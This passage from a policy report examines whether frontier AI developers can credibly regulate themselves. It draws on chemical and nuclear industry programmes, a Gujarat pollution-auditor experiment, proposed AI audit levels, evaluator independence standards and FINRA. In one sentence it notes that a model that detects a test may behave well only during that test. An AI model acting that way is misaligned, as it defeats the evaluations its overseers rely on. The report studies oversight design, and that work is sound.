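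The clean company joins, follows the code and gains 1. If nobody checks, the dirty company joins too, ignores the code and gains 8. Its presence may make the label less valuable, and the clean company will no longer join and follow the code if the label's worth to it falls below 5.

Now suppose the association expels any company it catches cheating, and does so before the company benefits from the label. With a 50% chance of being caught, the dirty company still expects to gain 3, which is half of 10 minus the fee of 2. It stops gaining from cheating only when the chance of being caught reaches 80%. An association that can't fine its members can take away only the benefits of membership, so it has to be good at catching cheaters.

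In 2003, Lenox and Jennifer Nash looked for this pattern in four trade association programmes, using a sample of more than 4,000 US companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Lenox reports that dirtier companies were more likely to join at least one programme, while cleaner companies were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members, and the less successful ones did not. Lenox and Nash suggest this only as a likely explanation. With four programmes in different industries, something else, such as what customers wanted, could account for the difference.

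Expulsion did at least make companies accept inspection. In 1991 the National Association of Chemical Distributors, whose members store and deliver chemicals for manufacturers, started a programme of its own. Nash describes how the association made it stricter in stages:

- It suspended several companies that missed the first deadline for assessing themselves, in July 1992. All of them later complied and rejoined.
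- In 1994 it began to require members to send their written policies to an outside verifier. Three companies refused, and it ended their membership in 1995.
- In 1998 it voted for outside inspections of members' sites, which it then required every three years. Nine companies lost their membership for refusing.

By April 2000 the inspectors had made more than 120 visits and found three companies whose systems were poor enough to need a second visit. These companies had a year to fix the problems. The terminations Nash describes were for refusing inspection, not for polluting. The standard inspection showed only that a company had the right procedures, not that they worked.

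Responsible Care required manufacturers to check the companies that handled their products, so a distributor might face a different inspection from every supplier. The distributors accepted a single audit because it was cheaper. Some manufacturers still wanted to know how workers actually unloaded a truck, and 18 of them paid for an additional type of inspection that covered this. A distributor that failed to satisfy manufacturers could lose business, which was a much greater threat than losing its membership in an association.

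Nash calls this "lead industry regulation", in which large companies set rules for the smaller ones they trade with. She suggests it may work better than rules that equals set for each other, but she had no data on whether the distributors' programme reduced harm. In AI, a bank or hospital group could likewise refuse to buy a model without an outside audit or a full report on its tests. If each buyer decides alone, they avoid most of the antitrust risk of a joint boycott.

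### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise safety standards at every plant. Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the operators' belief that one more serious accident, at anyone's plant, could end the whole industry. Operators also share the financial risk, because federal law requires every reactor operator to contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the insurance of the plant responsible.

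INPO regularly sends a team to inspect each plant. The team includes experienced staff from other operators, who know what a well-run plant looks like and can take good ideas back to their own plants. INPO then grades the plant and discusses its findings with the company's chief executive. At a yearly meeting, it tells the chief executives whose plants are doing well and whose are not. The reports stay confidential, which encourages staff to speak openly but prevents the public from using them to judge a plant.

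A poor grade can also raise an operator's insurance premiums. The operators insure their plants through a company they own jointly, which considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. The company requires INPO membership, so an operator that left INPO would have trouble insuring its plants.

Peer pressure still had limits. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the owner did not make the changes INPO wanted. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, learned that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then sent the company a damning assessment of its management, and the two most senior executives soon left.

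Operators took INPO's private criticism seriously largely because the NRC could close a plant. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Every operator knew that INPO could involve the agency, though it rarely needed to. King and Lenox write that INPO twice chose to share its assessment of a plant with the NRC, which then did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

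Rees considered INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and the operators gained experience. Every nuclear operator joined INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members, as they could for Responsible Care in the chemical industry. The case shows that peer inspection can work alongside a strong regulator, but it provides little evidence that peer inspection could replace one.

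### When promises led to compliance

A government can make self-regulation more effective without writing the rules itself. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied US industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had promised to police themselves under a federal policy that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. Short and Toffel wanted to know which of these promises led to better compliance.

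Companies were more likely to keep their word when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, but less likely if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment. A threatened company may promise whatever will satisfy the regulator, while one that volunteers is more likely to mean it. In *Virtue or Else*, a magazine report on the study, Ruvinsky sums this up as regulators' "watchful eyes more than their shaking fists" and quotes Short's suggestion that activists can provide "another set of eyeballs".

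Sites with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through on their commitments to regulate themselves. Self-regulation therefore worked worst for the companies that most needed to improve, and Short and Toffel concluded that it can't replace ordinary enforcement. Their study is observational, so the companies that regulators watched closely may have differed in other ways from the rest. It also concerned compliance with existing law, where inspectors knew what counted as a violation, while it is often unclear what would break a promise about AI.

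Politicians watched the six AI companies sign the Joint Commitment, but no inspectors were monitoring the companies' laboratories. Short and Toffel's evidence suggests that regular inspections would do more to make the companies keep the commitment than a sterner warning from the president.

### Do the same conditions hold for frontier AI?

These cases suggest five conditions that make self-regulation more likely to succeed. King's list in the Tuck School of Business article overlaps with them. He stresses impartial checks and pressure from government or campaigners, and adds a forum where members can revise the rules.

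| Condition | Chemical manufacturers in the 1990s | Nuclear operators | Frontier developers in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few companies | About 180 members, with many more companies outside | Several dozen, all of them members | Six in the FMF, with important rivals outside |
| Shared fate | Bhopal damaged the whole industry's name | One accident could threaten every plant, and operators share the cost of damage | Partial, since a rival's failure can also bring in customers |
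| Measurable outcomes | Toxic emissions, which the law made plants report | Inspection grades and plant records | Test scores and disclosed incidents, without a common measure |
| Sanctions | Expulsion, which the association never used | Peer pressure, insurance costs and referral to the regulator | None in the FMF's rules or the Joint Commitment |
| Credible state threat | Environmental laws, and the prospect of more | An agency that can close a plant | Laws in California, New York and the EU, but no federal equivalent of the NRC |

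Frontier AI's main advantage for self-regulation is its small number of companies. Six chief executives can easily meet, and each would notice if another stopped cooperating. But AI companies compete for customers, whereas nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in their own regions and lost nothing by teaching one another to run safer plants. An AI developer that let a rival's engineers inspect its laboratory could give away its research. The closest AI has come to peer inspection is OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 exchange of tests, which covered only models already on sale. Important rivals also remain outside the FMF, so even perfect cooperation among its members would leave much of the risk unaddressed.

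AI companies do share a reputation to some extent. Google, Nvidia and xAI signed the Joint Commitment too, although the summer's best-known break-ins involved other companies' models. But a business that loses confidence in one model can often switch to another within days, so a scandal at one developer may help the others. AI also has no equivalent of the law that makes every reactor operator help pay for one operator's accident. A similar arrangement would give developers a direct financial reason to worry about the least careful among them.

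Protecting a shared reputation is also an unreliable motive. King and Lenox observe that fishermen who protect their fishery must leave fish in the water, while a trade association can protect its members by changing what the public thinks. AI developers could do the same by publishing longer reports or signing more principles. The risk is greatest where outsiders can't check the results.

The comparison is probably weakest on measurement. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because a law required every large plant to report its emissions, whether or not it had joined. They doubted that a similar study would be possible in many other industries. AI has no such record. The worst harms have not happened and may give no warning. Developers can count jailbreaks, security breaches and near misses, but a low count may mean only that a company didn't look very hard.

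Better records might still not settle whether an AI programme works. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had data on 304 accidents and almost 24,000 yearly observations of individual plants, yet their main result was only borderline. Nobody will have that much data on half a dozen AI companies, so outsiders will have to judge an AI programme mainly by inspecting what developers do, as INPO does with reactors. Inspection is harder in AI because the technology changes quickly. Nuclear inspectors could spend years learning what a well-run plant looks like, but practices that worked on last year's AI models may not work on this year's.

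Adding sanctions would be difficult but not impossible. A developer expelled from the FMF would lose some goodwill and access to shared threat information, which is little compared with the income from a new model. The FMF's members also fund it, so it has reason to avoid driving them away. Insurers might have more influence if they charged careless developers more, but they would need to know which developers were careless. Losing FINRA membership is a much stronger penalty for brokerage firms, which generally can't deal with the public without it.

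Government pressure on AI developers is uneven. The fines that California can seek are a stronger sanction than anything in the early Responsible Care programme, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation can only test a model, not order a company to stop using it. If the FMF found that a member was ignoring a serious danger, it would have no federal agency like the NRC to refer the case to. It could warn officials or the press, but someone else would have to find the power to act.

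The Joint Commitment would bring an independent auditor into each company, which is one part of the nuclear system that AI companies lack. INPO's inspectors, though, work for a body that all the operators support, apply the same standards at every plant and can compare what they find. With six separate audits against six sets of standards, each company's board could learn a great deal without anyone finding out which company is the least safe.

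## Can outside auditors make self-governance credible?

Outside auditors can make a developer's safety claims more credible, provided the developer doesn't decide who they are, what they see or what they publish. The best evidence comes from an experiment in India, where pollution auditors reported far more honestly once the factories they inspected no longer chose and paid them. The six companies in the Joint Commitment have promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026, but each can still choose its own auditor and negotiate the terms.

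### Tests, reviews and audits

An outsider can test a developer's model, review the developer's own tests, or audit the whole company. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) covers tests and reviews but not company-wide audits.

Outside assessors test a model with their own methods. METR, for example, has tasks for measuring whether a model can do AI research by itself. Other testers attack a model's safeguards as a criminal might. Such tests can reveal dangers the developer never looked for.

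In a review, the assessor starts from the developer's work. It may rerun some of the tests, judge whether the tests measure the right thing, or check the reasoning from the scores to a decision. Rerunning a test is most useful when the result was close, such as a score just below a threshold. A review of documents alone can expose a weak argument, but it can't show whether staff did what the documents describe.

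Developers also bring in specialists, such as biologists, to help their own staff design tests. The Frontier Model Forum counts this as third-party assessment, although checking the company's claims isn't the specialists' main job.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", combined with a check of the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors need deep, secure access to non-public information for both.

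| | Outside test | Review of the developer's results | Full audit, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the method | The assessor | The developer chose the tests, and the assessor judges them | The auditor, within a standard process |
| What the outsider sees | A version of the model, sometimes with weaker safeguards | Test designs, results and reasoning, and sometimes a nearly identical model | Models, computing records, internal decisions and staff |
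| Who controls publication | Whoever the contract says | Whoever the contract says | The company publishes a summary, and the auditor confirms that it is fair |

The Forum's report leaves much of the control with developers. They decide when to bring in outsiders and how deep the work should go, and they should give assessors "only the minimum information necessary". The report sets no rule on publication and lists ways of sharing findings as future work. It also allows a company's own staff to carry out open-ended assessments if they are independent enough of the teams that ran the original tests. Brundage and colleagues don't consider such teams independent enough to provide credible assurance.

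Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had only an ordinary customer's access at the end of 2025. Developers sometimes didn't name their evaluators, and the contracts were usually confidential. Evaluators also depended on the developer's goodwill if they wanted to work on its next model.

### The Gujarat experiment

Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had a similar problem. The state required certain factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report them to the environmental regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system, which the researchers ran with the regulator.

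Their sample had 473 factories. They moved about half of them, picked at random, to a system with four changes:

- **Random assignment:** The factory no longer chose its auditor.
- **Central payment:** The auditor's money came from a common pool, not from the factory.
- **Fixed fee:** Every auditor earned the same amount per factory, enough to pay for proper measurements.
- **Re-checks:** A separate team repeated a random sample of the measurements.

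In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to those of the re-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the researchers' measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests they chose numbers that would pass.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the auditors' incentives, not from choosing better auditors.

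Factories under the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. The worst polluters made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties for extreme violations.

The researchers introduced the main changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. For instance, randomly assigning auditors without re-checking their work might have left them independent but careless.

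### What AI companies could copy

An auditor can have a financial reason to go easy on a client. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from one client and expects to keep it for four more years. A critical report carries a 50% chance of losing the client, so its expected cost is $400,000. A soft report carries a 5% chance of exposure, which would cost the auditor $2 million in other business, so its expected cost is only $100,000.

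When a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor does better by being lenient. The chance of its leniency being exposed would have to exceed 20% before honesty paid better. If someone else assigned and paid the auditor, it would lose nothing by being critical.

Paying auditors from a central fund is probably the easiest change to copy. *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, proposes that developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would convene its founding members to provide the first money. Six audits at $1 million each would cost $6 million, twice the Forum's operating revenue in 2025 but very little for companies of this size. However, the Forum's board is made up entirely of its member companies, so if the Forum controlled the fund, developers would still decide together who gets paid.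 The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) would have a separate body fund and accredit evaluators, because companies now select their own assessors.

Random assignment is harder for AI audits because the auditors aren't interchangeable. A team that specialises in biological weapons can't replace one that investigates whether a model deceives its users. Auditors also need security clearance from the company, and some will have ties to it or to a rival. One workable approach might be to choose at random from a shortlist of qualified teams without such ties. The company would have to give a reason for rejecting a team. Otherwise, it could keep rejecting teams until it got a lenient one.

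A fixed fee would need several rates, since a three-week test of one model costs much less than a year of auditing inside a company. The fee also has to be high enough, because auditors can protect their profit on a low fee by doing less work.

Re-checks may be the hardest part of the Gujarat audits to copy. Another team could return to the same chimney, but AI developers change their models and safeguards often, so a second auditor might be testing something different. The company would have to preserve the exact version the first auditor saw, along with its settings and records. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar check, in which a separate auditor with the same access repeats an audit.

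Gujarat also had numerical pollution limits and a regulator that received the reports. An equally honest AI auditor may have no agreed limit to compare its findings with.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can mislead people about the company's other risks. The public version of a model may be well protected while staff use a more dangerous version internally. A developer may change a filter the week after the audit. A model that is safe in a chat window may cause harm when it controls other software. A company with a secure public product may store its model weights carelessly.

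The proposal covers misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. It describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so readers can see how much an auditor checked and how much it took on trust.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | Access | What the audit could miss | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model, with some filters off, and a few internal documents | Gaps between written policy and practice, or undisclosed models | Already possible |
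| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings, records of computing and decisions, and interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, or sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data, any decision or member of staff, and continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, or tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
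| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware inspections, unannounced visits and several audit teams | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are loose estimates, and the dates assumed early investment. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk from its models among the first AAL-1 audits.

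The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for self-governance. At AAL-1, an auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, so it might conclude only that three weeks of tests showed no sign of a dangerous hacking ability. At AAL-2, the auditor could say that it had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure, which the public can't learn from a system card.

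The proposal also has rules for independence. A lead auditor shouldn't own shares in the company, and anyone moving between a developer and an audit firm should wait before starting the new job. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors, since even a fee that doesn't depend on the result leaves an auditor hoping for repeat business.

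Nobody has a detailed, widely accepted set of criteria for auditing AI companies, and qualified auditors are scarce. Auditors may avoid the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits they can't afford. At the highest levels of assurance, an auditor also has to be confident that the company has disclosed everything, which may be impossible when someone can carry a model's weights out of a building on a USB stick.

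Many of the proposal's 48 authors work for organisations that test AI or could sell audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. They know the work well, but they would also gain from a larger market for it. Their case for AAL-2 over AAL-1 is easy to check because the proposal lists what each level would miss. Outsiders have less information for judging the cost estimates and dates.

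### Conditions for independent evaluators

Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI, published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce, a non-profit research group, founded the network and chairs it. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, explains how it applies each part:

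- **Sufficient access:** SecureBio asks for a model close to the release version, and for another without safety filters. It says in its report if the access was inadequate. Otherwise readers might mistake a restricted test for a reassuring one.
- **Few conflicts of interest:** It sometimes accepts money for the cost of a test, but never on terms that depend on the result, and it discloses the funding. This guards against a developer buying a good report.
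- **Freedom of analysis:** It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions, so the developer can't limit it to tests the model will pass.
- **Transparent methods and results:** It publishes the tests, settings and results. A bare verdict would give readers nothing to check.
- **Protection of sensitive information:** It removes dangerous details and trade secrets, and states whether the cuts affect its conclusions. Developers can point out confidential material but can't delete unflattering findings.

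AEF-1 was written for evaluations, which can be short. In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for longer. The AI Evaluator Forum responded with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets five conditions. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

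| Condition in the letter | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent of the company, keep editorial control and have no other significant business with it | The company uses ownership, other contracts or fees to influence the findings |
| Several organisations with different expertise take part, and can say where they disagree | One team misses a danger outside its field, or the company hides a dissenting view |
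| Evaluators can speak directly to the board and publish their findings, after a short and limited process of redaction | Managers filter bad news, or confidentiality agreements bury it |
| The company can't retaliate over unflattering findings, and funding continues after them | Evaluators soften a report for fear of a lawsuit or lost income |
| Evaluators get the same access as senior staff who do comparable work, except to customers' data | The company shows them only what it wants them to see |

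The letter's condition that evaluators have enough access to search for themselves conflicts with the Frontier Model Forum's advice to provide the minimum information necessary. Under the Forum's approach, the developer decides what is necessary, so evaluators could miss a problem because they didn't know which document to request.

The letter's condition on funding rules out payment that depends on the findings, but a company could still choose its evaluator and pay it directly. Under that arrangement in Gujarat, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, when 59% actually did.

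Even the standard's rules on conflicts of interest have gaps. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the AEF-1 checklist covers evaluation staff who "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor, but not those who recently left the company, used to consult for it or are discussing a job there. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

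One evaluator on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, yet the standard's checklist correctly recorded no simultaneous employment. METR did disclose the conflict publicly, and Bak-Coleman relies on that disclosure, but a less open evaluator could have left it out under the checklist.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the network's twelve members have close ties to the AI industry through their funders and staff. Such ties don't show that the members' findings are wrong, and few people understand frontier models without having worked with the companies that build them. But they weaken any claim that evaluators are independent merely because they work for a different organisation. Longer disclosure periods and a ban on job discussions during an evaluation would fix part of the problem with little difficulty.

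### The auditors promised for 31 December

The Joint Commitment calls for each company's outside auditor to assess whether the company's internal controls work. The December deadlines specify little beyond when each company must hire an auditor.

| Question | What the six companies have promised | What the letter or the auditing proposal asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays the auditor? | Each company hires its own | Pay that doesn't depend on the findings, and funding that continues after a critical report |
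| Against which standard? | The company's own controls, with its internal standards due a month later | The company's claims and policies, the law and the industry's best practice |
| With what access? | Not specified | The same access as senior staff who do comparable work |
| What does the public see? | No requirement to publish | Findings and evidence, with limited redactions |
| By when? | A date for hiring, but none for finishing | Continuing work, with new reviews after major changes |

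A company could meet the deadline by hiring either an auditor that satisfies every condition in the letter or a friendly consultant who spends two weeks reading its policies.

The accord's wording suggests a minimum depth for the audit. An AAL-1 audit can't reliably find gaps between a company's documents and its practice, so it can't establish whether the controls work. That requires at least an AAL-2 audit, which takes months. An auditor hired on 31 December would be unlikely to deliver a credible result before spring 2027, and a much quicker result would be a reason for doubt.

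The White House commitments don't name any auditors, but some developers already work with likely candidates. According to Bak-Coleman, OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, would be one of its embedded assessors. METR's assessment of Anthropic came out the same month. Neither arrangement is evidence that the developer has chosen its auditor under the commitments.

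Goodfire's case shows how hard it is for assessors to be independent in a small industry. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but wouldn't forbid the work on that ground alone. The public announcements don't say whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A rival's stake could make an assessor too harsh, or give OpenAI an excuse to dismiss fair criticism.

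The six companies could answer most of these questions by publishing their contracts with auditors, with trade secrets removed. Brundage and colleagues note that OpenAI has already published excerpts from its agreements for pre-release testing. The contracts would show who pays, what the auditor can see and whether it can publish, months before any findings are ready.

### Too few auditors

In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum wrote that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. If six companies hire assessors at once, they may have to share a small group of experts or accept weaker ones.

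An auditor shared by several companies may still depend too much on each one's fees. In other industries, rules often treat an auditor's independence as at risk when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An AI auditor with all six companies as equal clients, and no other work, would get about 17% of its fees from each. To get below 15%, it would need at least seven equal clients, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire it. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit for AI may have to be higher, or that auditors may need other kinds of work.

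They propose to enlarge the pool of auditors by pairing big accounting and security firms with AI specialists, and by training academic researchers. Former employees of a developer could do narrow technical work under a lead auditor with no such ties. This is a sensible compromise, but it takes time, and rapid growth could fill the field with auditors who can do little more than complete a checklist. The EU's AI Office has also begun to consider who should qualify, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop on the subject. Certification by an industry body could help later, but not by 31 December.

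### No settled standard

Financial auditors can check a company's books against detailed accounting rules, but AI auditors mostly have the company's own policies, laws with few specific requirements, and guidance that describes what developers already do. A company with vague policies could therefore pass an audit more easily than one with demanding policies.

Auditors can still check facts without a common standard or an agreed level of acceptable risk. They can check whether the company ran the tests it described, on the model it released, before releasing it. They can also find out whether anyone changed the pass mark after seeing the results, and who, if anyone, overruled the safety staff. Such findings would have been useful when OpenAI's executives reportedly dismissed internal warnings in 2026.

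However, an auditor can confirm that a company kept its promise even if the promise was very weak. Auditors should therefore report separately on whether the company followed its rules and whether the rules are any good. Auditors that work with several companies could also compare them, which would inform a future standard better than six unconnected reports.

### Security risks from deep access

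Auditors who can examine a model's weights or the details of its safeguards could leak that information or have it stolen. An auditor with several clients could also reveal one developer's secrets to another, accidentally or deliberately. These risks are good reasons to limit how auditors work, but they are a weaker argument for excluding them, since developers already trust some of their own staff with the same material.

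Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work in the company's offices or on monitored computers, and that only some of the auditors see the most sensitive information. Companies use similar arrangements when a rival considers buying them. Technical tools could also let an auditor run a test without seeing the model's weights or showing the company the questions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such tool, PySyft, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

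These precautions slow the work, and a company could use them to obstruct an auditor it dislikes. The proposal therefore includes quick, independent mediation of disputes over access. Under the proposal, an auditor should also draw a negative conclusion when a company withholds something without good reason, as financial auditors sometimes do. The six companies' deadlines include neither protection.

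Access doesn't guarantee a useful result either, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). An evaluator working inside the company still needs a clear question, a valid test and enough time. It may also come to share the company's view of its own problems, which is one reason for the letter to ask for several evaluators.

### False assurance

A weak audit can do more harm than no audit if it makes customers and officials less vigilant. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A company could use a favourable report in its advertising, or cite it in court as proof that it had been careful.

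For decades, many people have believed that a clean financial audit rules out fraud, although auditors promise much less. Enron and the German payments company Wirecard both had auditors before they collapsed. People may overestimate AI audits even more, because a finding can go out of date within days of a change to the model, and a model that detects a test may behave well only during the test.

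Clearer reports would help. OpenAI argues that an evaluation report should state which claim the test was designed to examine and what evidence shows that the result is valid. For instance, a test of what a model can do doesn't show how well its safeguards would resist an attack. Brundage and colleagues would have the report also state the level of assurance, and would let a finding lapse when the conditions behind it change. An AAL-1 report could then state that the auditor relied on the company's word for most of its information.

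Auditors also need the right to publish their findings and correct misleading summaries, because a company can quote only the most favorable sentence from even a carefully worded report. Where disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's to keep its findings from being taken out of context.

An honest report also has to reach someone who can act on it. Auditors in Gujarat reported to a regulator that could punish or close factories, which is probably why more accurate reports led to cleaner air. Under the Joint Commitment, auditors will report to a committee of the company's own board. That committee can delay a launch but doesn't have to tell anyone outside the company what it learns.

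## Would an industry regulator modelled on FINRA work for AI?

A regulator like FINRA, which polices American brokerage firms, could work for AI if the law required every frontier developer to join and a government agency could step in when the regulator was too lenient. FINRA has compulsory membership and government oversight, but its record is mixed. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have neither.

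### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation, but every brokerage firm and individual broker must register with it to trade securities, as Thomas (2026) explains in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. It has more than 3,000 member firms, and industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. That budget is almost as large as that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA.

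FINRA writes rules on matters such as ethical conduct, record-keeping and how firms supervise their staff. The SEC requires a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry, and has the final say on the rules. A major change goes out for public comment and needs the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. A minor change takes effect on publication, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it.

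FINRA inspects firms and investigates suspected violations. It can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. A firm that objects can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

This system took decades to develop. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes how the SEC's role grew after Congress gave it reserve powers over the stock exchanges in 1934. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted the government to keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hoped it would never have to use it. Self-regulation left gaps, so in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to approve and change the private bodies' rules, and to enforce the law directly. Congress didn't generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) until 1983, according to *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion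 article by the public-affairs executive Joseph Hoefer.

### Why the threat of government enforcement matters

A company that cares only about money will follow a rule if compliance costs less than the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. Suppose an AI developer would save $11 million by skipping a required safety test, and the fine is $40 million. If the regulator catches one violation in five, the expected penalty is $8 million, so the developer skips the test. The developer would run the test if the regulator caught three in ten, because the expected penalty would then be $12 million.

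An SRO's members usually prefer a low chance of being caught cheating their customers. In *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (2005), the economists Peter DeMarzo, Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty modelled an SRO that acts in its members' interests when it chooses how often to investigate them for cheating and how heavily to punish them. They found that it investigates less often than customers would want, because control over enforcement gives the members market power even if they otherwise compete. If the government can also investigate, the SRO becomes stricter, but only by enough to keep the government from stepping in.

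In the same example, five developers would save $3 million, $7 million, $11 million, $15 million and $19 million by skipping the test, and each skipped test causes $20 million in expected harm to the public. A government agency could take over enforcement and catch half of all violations. The expected penalty would then be $20 million, enough to make all five run the test. But taking over costs the agency money, so it steps in only if the harm it would prevent exceeds that cost. The SRO picks the lowest detection rate, in steps of ten percentage points, that keeps the agency from taking over.

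| Agency's cost of taking over | Skipped tests the agency will tolerate | SRO's detection rate | Developers that skip the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 million | 5 | 0% | 5 |
| $50 million | 2 | 30% | 2 |
| $30 million | 1 | 40% | 1 |

The agency never takes over in these cases, but its ability to do so determines how strict the SRO is. An agency with skilled testers and access to the models can take over easily. If it has neither, its threat to take over is not credible, and the SRO has no reason to inspect anyone.

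This reasoning assumes that a company can pay the penalty. Thomas points out that AI developers may ignore much of their liability for a catastrophe, because it would bankrupt them anyway. An AI regulator would therefore need to catch violations before a release and impose immediate penalties, such as suspending the launch. DeMarzo and his colleagues also studied fraud against customers, and AI developers have even less commercial reason to want strict rules that protect people who aren't their customers.

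### What FINRA's record shows

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, provides the best-known evidence on misconduct in the industry. It covers all US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the share was above 15%. Past offenders were five times as likely to commit misconduct as the average adviser. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but many found new ones in the industry, often at firms whose other advisers also had worse records.

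FINRA can bar a broker permanently, so the number of repeat offenders suggests that it is too lenient. However, the study doesn't compare FINRA with another kind of regulator, so it can't show that a government agency would have done better. Many of the advisers also answered to the SEC or to state regulators. The records include only misconduct that somebody noticed and reported, so a stricter regulator might produce more records.

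Another benefit of FINRA is its public database of advisers' disciplinary histories, which made the study by Egan and his colleagues possible. AI has nothing similar, and an AI regulator could create such a database even if its penalties were weak.

Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, said its fines were too low (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*). According to Bennett, some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay a multimillion-dollar fine from time to time than to meet their obligations. In the terms of the example above, the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is too small to deter them.

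FINRA has also been slow to use a newer power to label high-risk firms "restricted" as a warning to investors. It labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. However, SLCG advises securities litigation firms, which may make it quicker than FINRA to see a problem.

Two scandals led to reforms. In 1994, researchers noticed that dealers in many shares avoided prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. The SEC responded by requiring more public representatives on the governing board. Bernie Madoff's investment fraud later prompted FINRA to open an office for whistleblowers. The SEC had missed that fraud too, so government supervision doesn't guarantee that misconduct will be detected.

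Thomas says the SEC has repeatedly compared self-regulation with the alternatives and concluded that self-regulation's expertise, flexibility and lower cost outweigh the risk of capture, where a regulator serves the companies it is meant to police. Those reviews are some evidence for self-regulation, but the SEC was partly judging a system it runs.

### The AI proposals of 2026

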